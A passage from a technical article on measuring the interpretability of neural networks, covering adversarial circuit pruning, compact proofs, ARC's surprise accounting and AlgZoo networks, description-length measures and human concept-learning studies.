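Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for circuits whose nodes are subcomponents at particular token positions. In one case, the model reads `< u , v` and should predict `>`. They pruned the model in two ways. In the simpler one, they looked for a small set of subcomponents that gives the right answer when everything else is off. In the stricter one, an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to remove.

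| Prediction | Full model's probability | Nodes with simple pruning | Nodes with adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| `>` after `< u , v` | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

Switching pruning tests within a single model changed circuit size by a factor of 25 in one case and 11 in the other. These effects are about as large as the 16-fold difference between Gao and colleagues' dense and weight-sparse models, though the units differ.

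The small circuits leave out parts that the model relies on. The six-node circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, because the circuit lacks the parts that favour other words. Under adversarial removal, that probability falls below 0.0005. For the bracket, removing the output of layer 1's attention from the full model lowers the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on that layer. Removing the same parts from the 158-node circuit, with everything else switched off, leaves the probability near 1. With an adversary, it falls to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

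The larger circuit shows how the model carries information about the opening bracket forward. Attention in layer 1 moves some of this information to the position of `v`, partly because it generally attends to recent tokens. This helps trigger a more specific search in layer 2 for an opening bracket or similar mark. Two MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 then favour the angled bracket in particular. Removing both lowers the probability of `>` to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing marks instead, so it still has the information that something is open.

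The researchers traced these pathways without understanding all 158 nodes. They couldn't work out what one of the attention subcomponents responds to, and they describe their account as incomplete. The small circuits were easier to follow and identified some of the main pathways. A six-node circuit from a similar prompt about a prince predicted "his" when the researchers ran it on the princess prompt, which suggests that "his" is the model's default.

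The true circuit may also have fewer than 158 nodes, because an adversary that works on a single prompt can exploit noise specific to that prompt. The main limit on the adversary here is its budget of four steps.

The researchers also tested whether they understood a subcomponent well enough to edit it. They chose one that is active at the start of emoticons and changed what it writes so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but had some side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and the side effects. They picked this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so it's a favourable example.

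### Short lists of parts and short accounts of a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues raise an objection to their own approach. VPD shortens the description of the parameters that an input uses, which they regard as only a proxy for their goal of a short description of the computation those parameters carry out.

The difference comes from how parts interact. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two subcomponents each add 0.6 to that input. Either one alone leaves the neuron at zero, but together they produce 0.2, so understanding each subcomponent separately isn't enough. With 205 active subcomponents there are 20,910 pairs, and a list of the 205 doesn't show which pairs interact or how. The circuits above don't show this either, because they give each connection only a single number for its influence on one prompt, which isn't enough to calculate the model's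 output. The researchers' early results suggest that interactions within MLPs may be simpler than the worst case, though they don't consider this firm evidence.

Rank can also understate the complexity of a single subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits, in which the weights of eight circuits can add up to one rank-one matrix. By rank, that matrix is as simple as a matrix for one circuit, but it does eight different jobs. The penalty on frequently used subcomponents should break it up, but there may be other cases where neither rank nor this penalty is enough. There is not yet a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

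## Measuring the length of the explanation instead of the circuit

Some researchers measure the explanation itself rather than count the parts a network uses. They ask how long an argument must be to get from the network's weights to a claim about its behaviour, and how much of that behaviour the argument leaves unexplained. This kind of measure should capture the difference in the alphabet example near the start, where rewiring the letters left the circuit at 26 edges but made the explanation much longer.

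### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a tiny transformer with one attention head and no MLP. The model's task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

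The model's attention head copies whatever it attends to, and raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49 and the others are much smaller, 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets about 23%.

Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation on the model's weights that produces a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The other is a general argument that this calculation never gives a figure above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues approximate the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They wrote 102 versions, which include these:

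| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives how many numbers someone would still have to look up after accepting the proof's assumptions about how the model works. Brute force involves no such assumptions and requires running the model on every input, so there are 64 output scores to look up for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

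The cubic proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It only has to check simplified sequences made of the largest number, the last number and one other, because if the model is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it is right on the sequence itself. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with size. They put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst case within it.

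The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume the most harmful possible value for any part of the model it doesn't explain. The adversary in parameter decomposition plays a similar role, but it only searches for harmful combinations, whereas a proof has to cover all of them.

The benefit of understanding a model is clearest when proof length stays fixed. The refinement in the table separates what varies a lot from what barely varies, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same number of operations. Gross and colleagues also compared models under the same type of proof. Some of their proofs treat the attention scores as a single scale that rises with the size of the number. Models that fit this description more closely tended to have tighter bounds, and in the clearest case the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

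Across all 102 versions, however, more understanding was associated with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression, where a shorter file usually loses more detail. An explanation therefore has to be scored on length and tightness together, by how tight the bound is for a proof of a given length or how short the proof is for a given bound.

The approach scales well to longer inputs. When the model reads 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof still guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% and takes less than two minutes.

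Deeper networks are harder because small errors compound. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which has a close, simpler approximation. But a proof that uses these approximations must allow for the worst way their errors could combine. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

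*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations produced by any method. But the length of a proof mostly measures computation done by a machine. Gross and colleagues don't count the general argument, which is the part a person would read, because it is much shorter than the list of the model's weights. They had already worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

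### Allowing best guesses in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's main objection, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to rule out every interaction between parts of a network, including ones that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Proving that something has no structure is hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is a reasonable guess because nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common.

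ARC wants explanations that use this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation is a best guess made by assuming that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, and it can change when someone points out more structure. For the largest-number model, ARC's heuristic explanation follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are.

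Researchers who draw circuits already reason this way when they assume that no other part of the network cancels the effect they have found. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that this assumption can fail badly, because pruning can create an effect by deleting the parts that cancel it. The reliability of a heuristic explanation therefore depends on how well researchers have searched for structure.

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting:

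total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, or equivalently its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who has the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound but, unlike those, are both in bits, so one can add them.

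### A circuit that is always true

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that take the same eight inputs. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on every input, and the task is to explain why.

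Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so the results contain 256 bits of surprise.

**The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so pointing this out costs 1 bit. With random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four. The remaining surprise is

256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits,

and the total falls to 107.25.

The NOT gates follow a pattern that takes 15 bits to describe. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In all later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair therefore takes one bit, and there are 15 pairs, eight where the inputs enter and seven later.

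The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. At the input, paired wires always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation. If one gate in a pair is an AND and the other is an OR, the correlation is preserved. If both are the same type, it disappears on average. Which gates match has not yet been specified, so the two cases are treated as equally likely. After three layers, the correlation is −0.125.

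An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both inputs are FALSE. For unrelated inputs the chance is 0.25, and the correlation lowers it to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125, which leaves

256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits.

Adding the 16 bits for the explanation so far gives 107.17. The new observation cost 15 bits and saved 15.08.

**Every AND is paired with an OR.** This holds for all seven pairs of gates and adds 7 bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. The OR of any statement and its negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains about the output.

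| What the explanation has pointed out | Bits for the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates is half the reason the circuit works, but it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that required a clear improvement at every step would have stopped before finding the real explanation. The greedy searches for small circuits had the same weakness, because they could not delete two cancelling nodes at once.

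ARC can be fairly sure that 23 bits is the minimum because of how it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR. About one in 8.4 million random circuits of the same shape would have all 23 of these features. If the amount of surprise in an explanation matches the amount of selection it took to produce the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

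The circuit takes 45 bits to specify, with one bit for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 wires that could have a NOT gate. The explanation fixes 23 of those bits. The other 22 describe the top half, and any choice there would have worked as long as the bottom half was its negation. A measure of circuit size would count all the gates equally, whether or not one half was the negation of the other.

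If a network has simply memorised some facts, there may be no neater explanation than a lookup table. ARC would accept the table as the explanation if it had the lowest total surprise. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes how ARC has also used surprise accounting to judge whether it fully understands small trained networks.

### Why the smallest equivalent circuit explains nothing

The smallest circuit with the same behaviour has no AND, OR or NOT gates and outputs TRUE whatever its inputs are. It fully describes what ARC's circuit does, but doesn't explain why ARC's arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE.

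Pruning with mean ablation would find this summary. The final gate's output is always TRUE, so its average is TRUE, and replacing the whole circuit with that average causes no errors. The measured circuit size would be zero.

A reader of ARC's post asked how surprise accounting differs from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, since both add the length of an explanation to whatever it leaves unexplained. The reply was that MDL chooses a model for a given set of data. Here the data would be the 256 inputs, each labelled TRUE, and MDL would choose the model that always outputs TRUE. A heuristic explanation has to account for why the given model behaves as it does, and can't choose a different one.

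MDL can still help explain networks if the description covers a network's internal workings and not just its outputs, as in parameter decomposition.

Another reader asked how one would establish the fact to be explained in a real model, where nobody can check every input. The proposed answer was sampling. One could observe that a model does something harmful less than once in a million samples, find the explanation of this with the lowest total surprise, and use that explanation to estimate how often the harm should occur. In the Boolean example, someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably find the same 23-bit explanation, and could then conclude that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

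### A formal definition for explanations made of parts

Gauderis and colleagues define description length for explanations of any network that one can draw as boxes connected by wires. They separate the diagram from what each box computes, because the same function can have many diagrams. An explanation then assigns a human-readable meaning to each box. Its description length is the sum of two complexities:

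total = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the total number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function inside each box. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to specify how those functions translate into terms a person understands.

They prove that the shortest explanation never takes more bits than this total, because someone who has the diagram, the functions and the translation can work out the explanation from them.

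Their numerical example is a simple classifier that reads 64 features and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Representation complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes for animal and colour, sharing an earlier box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but colour no longer uses the shared box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

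Cutting the unnecessary wire saves 80 bits. By Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, this shortens the total description as long as the new boxes don't take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. They argue that interpretation gets no harder because the change separates colour from animal, but they don't quantify this.

The criterion follows directly from the definition, since the total is the sum of the two terms. A stronger result also holds. If the code ranks diagrams by ease of interpretation in the same order as people would, compressing the diagram never lengthens the total. But building such a code requires already knowing which diagrams people find easier to interpret, which is what researchers hoped to learn from the number of bits.

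The total is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, so reducing the total doesn't necessarily reduce that length. For example, if the shortest explanation needs 500 bits, it still needs 500 after the total falls from 2,096 to 1,744.

Gauderis and colleagues' framework also treats weight-sparse transformers as a special case. The other methods it covers redraw the diagram of an existing network, while sparse training produces a new network with its own diagram.

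### The same explanation in different codes

All these figures depend on the choice of code. Gauderis and colleagues call their values of 8 and 16 bits naive and say that the direction of the change matters more than the exact constants. But different constants can reverse the direction. If each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description, at 2,273 bits against 2,275 for the best of the divided diagrams, so splitting the network into parts would no longer make it simpler by this measure.

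ARC's example has a similar weakness. Pointing out the final OR takes 1 bit only because ARC assumes that gates are AND or OR with equal probability. If three-quarters of gates were ANDs, an OR would take 2 bits, each pair of unlike gates would take about 1.4 bits instead of 1, and the full explanation would take about 27 bits. ARC acknowledged in the exchange with readers that the choice of probabilities is somewhat arbitrary and that it had not found a principled way to make it. The effect is small here, because 27 is still far below 107, but a different choice could easily reverse the ranking of two explanations of nearly equal length.

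The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages but not on the string. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. It hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it may exceed the length of an explanation short enough for a person to read.

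The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows, as in the alphabet example. ARC's 23 bits don't include De Morgan's laws, so a reader who doesn't know them could have the whole explanation and still not see why the circuit is always true. Comparisons in bits are most trustworthy when both explanations are for the same reader, use the same code and differ greatly in length.

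### Short explanations that take too long to use

A more basic objection is that bits measure the length of a message, not the work of using it. "Run the model on every possible input" is a short argument, but carrying it out for the model that reads 20 numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

Gross and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts operations, which makes brute force the longest proof. Surprise accounting doesn't count the estimator's operations, so one could design an estimator with a single switch that makes it test all 256 inputs. The explanation would then be "turn on the switch", which takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise. That is shorter than the 23-bit explanation but gives no insight, because the estimator does all the computation. A fair comparison has to fix how much computation the estimator may do.

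Gauderis and colleagues accept the general point. They write that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of people, and they suggest that Finzi and colleagues' "epiplexity" might be a better one.

Epiplexity is a version of MDL with a time limit. Among all programs P that finish within T steps, one finds the program that minimises

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

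where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data X. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The other term is the part that looks random to such an observer.

Pseudorandom numbers show what the time limit changes. A generator can stretch a secret seed of 128 bits into a million digits that look random. With unlimited time, one could try every seed, so the data contain little more than 128 bits plus a short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with a realistic time limit and no seed, nearly all of the million bits are random and there is almost no structure to learn. (The result assumes that secure generators exist.)

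Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the digits quickly, so the difficulty is finding this short description. Interpretability researchers can face the same difficulty if a network has a short explanation that nobody can find. They may also find a short explanation that takes too long to apply.

A time limit can also make the better description longer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a pattern of cells on a grid changes at each step. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules and the starting pattern to predict what will happen. An observer with less time does better to learn what kinds of object appear, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave. Describing these objects takes many more bits than describing the rules, but it lets the observer make predictions without simulating every cell. Similarly, a neural network's weights determine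 everything it does, but using them to predict its behavior is slow for a person.

This is a reason not to automatically prefer the shortest explanation. For the string-closing circuit, a sentence about how the attention head finds the opening quote makes the explanation longer, but it saves the reader from multiplying queries by keys.

Epiplexity is also an imperfect measure of human understanding. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks on data, and they measure time in arithmetic operations. A limit on arithmetic operations doesn't account for the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, or that they recognise familiar patterns instantly.

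ARC doesn't intend its explanations for human readers. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, says that people would not be able to understand them. A computer would find them during training and use them to check the model automatically. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC described the current hope that a structured network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with roughly as many. Estimators with an adjustable computing budget would use the explanation to answer questions about the network. Unstructured details would take more computing time instead of making the explanation longer. Such an explanation could be as short as the network allows and still be far too long for anyone to read.

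## Tiny networks that are hard to understand

A network with a few hundred weights fits on one page, so an explanation of it should at least be short enough to read. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, to test whether anyone could fully understand networks this small. The collection has four families of recurrent networks and transformers, each trained on a different task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

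These networks update a set of hidden neurons each time they read a number:

new values = ReLU(W × old values + u × latest number)

ReLU replaces negative results with zero. After the last number, another set of weights, V, turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the highest score gives the answer. With d neurons and n numbers, u has d weights, W has d² and V has nd. ARC analysed three of these networks, using random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero:

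| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

### What ARC means by full understanding

For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, not by running it on examples and extrapolating to other inputs. A very crude estimate for the largest network would be 10%, because it chooses among ten positions.

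ARC judges estimates by surprise accounting, which adds the number of bits in the explanation to the number left unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network. Picking the best of about a thousand random networks would be 10 bits of selection, and picking the best of a trillion would be 40. Nobody knows the exact figure for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

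ARC also has an easier test, in which the estimate only has to be as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Even this test is hard to pass, because sampling a small network takes so little computation. The 432-parameter network needs about 2,900 multiplications per sequence, so running it on 10,000 sequences takes about 29 million, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. This measures the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

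### Ten parameters in 40 bits

With only two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. Call the first number x and the second y. ARC shows that the scores always differ by

score of second position − score of first position = ax − by

where a and b are positive. If a and b were equal, this would be positive exactly when x is larger than y, and the network would never make a mistake. But ReLU switches neurons on and off, so a and b have different values in six regions of the plane of possible pairs.

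Four of these regions lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and for those we only need to know which of a and b is larger. The line runs through the other two, where a and b must be almost equal. In each of these two regions, they agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), an 11-bit coincidence.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 weights is positive or negative | 10 |
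| Whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger, in 4 regions | 4 |
| That a and b are almost equal, in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Before these checks, ARC rescaled the neurons so that the weights in u became +1 and −1. The rescaling adds no bits because it leaves the network's outputs unchanged and doesn't depend on the particular weights.

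The tiny mismatch between a and b also determines the error rate. It tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line x = y, leaving two thin wedges of pairs that the network gets wrong. Every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating such a low rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of sequences, while ARC's calculation took only a handful of operations.

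Almost nothing is left unexplained, so the total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. The total could be about 36 bits, because the 4 bits for comparing a and b seem to repeat the 4 bits above them in the table. In each of the four regions away from the line, only one neuron is on, so the ratio of a to b is just the size of one of the weights in W.

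ARC also used the analysis to build a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. One neuron ends with the amount by which y exceeds x, and the other with the amount by which x exceeds y. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second.

### Why checking every region stops working

Going through the regions one by one is a brute-force method, and ARC accepts it only because there are six. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If checking each region added one bit to the explanation, and each weight took 32 bits, an explanation of the 432-parameter network would take more bits than its weights once there were about 14,000 regions.

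The 32-parameter network is already complex enough that ARC didn't want to rely on brute force. It contains approximate symmetries, which let a single check cover several regions. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and amounts of computation. With these, it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding than it was for the 10-parameter network. Here too, the analysis led to a better, hand-built network with an accuracy of 99.99%.

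### Five readable neurons out of 16

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked at what individual neurons compute. Neurons 2 and 4 are nearly isolated from the rest, since they receive almost nothing from other neurons. Neurons 6 and 7 receive strong connections only from those two. After rescaling, the connections that matter are all close to +1 or −1. With weights of exactly that size, the four neurons would respond to the sequence 6, 8, 5, 9 like this:

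| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number is below the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest. When the network reads the 5, neuron 7 is 3 because 5 is three below 8, while neuron 6 is 1 because it ignores the 8 and compares the 5 with the 6. Neuron 1 also does the same but ignores the number two places before the latest.

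Sparse connections made these neurons readable. Each neuron has 17 incoming weights, 16 from the hidden neurons and one from the input. In ARC's account, only 15 of the 85 weights leading into these five neurons matter, so a reader can work out what each neuron does from two to five weights. This supports the idea behind Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, and here the sparsity arose without special training.

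Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't read them in the same way. It also hasn't accounted for its approximations. A weight close to but not exactly 1 causes a small error at every step, and these errors matter more for neurons that build on several others. So ARC knows roughly what five neurons do but can't derive the 95.3% from that.

Node counts don't predict this difficulty. The string-closing circuit, which is easy to follow, has 12 nodes, not many fewer than this network's 16 neurons. The edge counts differ more, at nine and 432. But the 32-parameter network has fewer edges than some of the circuits researchers have read by hand in larger models, and ARC still isn't certain that it fully understands that network. Much of the difference in difficulty comes from the standard of understanding, since nobody has derived the string-closing circuit's accuracy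 from its weights.

### The larger network is the clearer one

ARC based a general design on neurons 1 and 6. Each neuron tracks a leave-one-out maximum, meaning the largest number when one position is ignored. This equals the overall maximum unless the ignored position holds the largest number, in which case it equals the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to find the answer.

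| | Trained network | Hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 16 | 22 |
| Weights, including any zeros | 432 | 726 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 99% |
| Do people know how it works? | Partly | Yes |

People understand the hand-built network better than the trained one, even though the trained one has fewer neurons and weights and would be more interpretable judged by size alone. The hand-built network also makes about a fifth as many mistakes. Its weight count assumes that it has the same layout as the trained network.

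Description length might rank the two networks the other way round. The hand-built network follows a regular design, so a short program could probably generate its weights, while the trained network's dense weights have no known pattern. If so, the example is evidence against node and edge counts as measures of interpretability, but not against description length.

The comparison is weaker evidence about trained networks. ARC understands the hand-built network because it designed it, and a trained network with 22 neurons could be just as confusing as the one with 16. But the extra neurons might make a trained network easier to understand. Sixteen neurons are too few for ARC's design, so the trained network must use some other solution, perhaps one in which several quantities share the same neurons. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits when they added neurons without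 adding nonzero weights. A direct test would be to train 22-neuron networks with a penalty on nonzero weights and check whether they learn the leave-one-out maxima.

### What readers found in the 432-parameter network

Several people tried to interpret this network after ARC published it. One reader of ARC's post on LessWrong, a discussion site, found a formula for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8:

value ≈ p × (largest number so far) + q × (second-largest so far, or 0 if negative)

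Here p and q depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' values, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader called this "far from a complete explanation by your standards", though it would satisfy many researchers. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

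Martin Keane made progress on the positions by setting every number except the largest two to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100% and made its workings easier to see. As the network processes the sequence, the values of the hidden neurons move along a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle along this spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large helps the network determine whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The spiral and the correction use the same few combinations of neurons, which fits the suspicion that the network has to store several things in the same place.

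Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy. The smallest circuit that does the task is therefore nearly the whole network, so pruning can't help much.

A commenter asked whether Keane could use this account to estimate accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once that is fixed, ReLU acts linearly, so all the steps combine into a single linear map. The map depends on which position holds the largest number and which holds the second largest, so ten positions give 90 maps. These maps are simpler than they could be, since three directions explain 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction explains 87–93% when it comes second.

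This calculation covers only sequences in which the other eight numbers are zero. The network makes no mistakes on those, so the analysis can't yet explain why it gets 4.7% of ordinary sequences wrong.

### Would a weaker standard be enough?

Most people would say they understood a network long before they met ARC's standard. They would usually be satisfied once they could say what each neuron does and predict which inputs cause mistakes, even without calculating how often those inputs occur. The bracket-counting circuit passes that weaker test. In Cammarata's survey of GPT-2 XL, every neuron with one main meaning counts toward understanding, but under ARC's standard, five readable neurons don't count until they help predict the network's accuracy.

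In *Competing with sampling*, ARC writes that it seeks full understanding by an algorithm, whereas nearly all other interpretability research seeks partial understanding by humans. In an exchange with readers about chess programs, ARC said that a good explanation should predict how often a program wins, but that no one could use it to explain the rules of chess to a human.

The readers' results show that people can learn useful things about the 432-parameter network, despite the failure to explain it by the strict standard. That standard is still useful because it reveals gaps that a plausible account can hide. For example, a formula that fits four neurons to within 1% sounds nearly complete, but its shortcomings appear when someone tries to use it to predict the error rate. ARC also points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so understanding such a model completely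 would require being able to understand networks like these.

### The challenge in late 2026

ARC's open challenge is to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy versions. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, though still short of full understanding.

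In August 2026, Paul Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was rejoining the organisation as executive director. A comment on ARC's behalf said that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". Another commenter reported that a private tool called ATLAS had computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, which matches the sampled figure to six decimal places. Two independent figures would normally not match so closely unless the sample had tens of billions of sequences, so both may come from the same sample, which would guarantee the match. A single matching figure also wouldn't meet the challenge, which requires a method that works across many versions of the network.

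By mid-November, ARC's list of posts included no solution. ARC's public contest for better estimates, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, uses networks with random weights, with which ARC has had more success. ARC can estimate the average output of a random multi-layer perceptron more efficiently than sampling can. It does this by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer.

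That method treats the weights as typical random numbers, but training makes weights depend on one another. In the smallest network, for example, training brought a and b to within 1 part in 2,048. An estimate that ignores this dependence can be badly wrong. In a 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers describes the ideas for detecting and using such structure as half-baked, and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

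## Experiments on whether people understand smaller models better

The people who studied ARC's tiny networks chose what to work on, and nobody gave them a larger network for comparison, so their difficulties can't show how much size affects understanding. Measuring that effect would take a controlled experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to smaller or larger circuits and then test what they understood. Nobody appears to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with logical rules, models that predict house prices, and single units of image classifiers.

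### Circuits that people have judged

A few recent studies showed circuits to people, but for other purposes. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) asked 33 people to rate circuits from image classifiers on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 3.65 for how closely a circuit related to the image, 4.0 for diversity and 4.45 for how prototypical its concepts looked. These ratings show that people found the circuits sensible, but not that people could predict what the classifier would do.

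In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), six people checked the researchers' interpretations of circuit parts, taking a median of 44 minutes. Neither study set out to compare circuits of different sizes. According to its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025), a Northeastern University project asks people about their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, not whether they understand smaller models better.

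Studies of sparse models have mostly used language models instead of people as readers. Korznikov and colleagues defend this by citing earlier evidence that their automated score agrees closely with people's judgements of neurons. This is a reasonable defence for single neurons, but it doesn't show that language models and people find the same circuits hard to follow.

### Shorter rules are easier to learn

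Psychologists have long studied a related idea, that a concept is hard to learn when its shortest description is long. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested this on a much wider range of concepts than any earlier study. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas that varied in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of the nuclei. A screen showed which amoebas belonged to an invented species and which didn't. After 10 to 20 seconds the screen disappeared, and participants had to classify every amoeba.

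Feldman measured each concept by the number of terms in the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "large and dark, or large and light" has four terms but reduces to "large", which has one.

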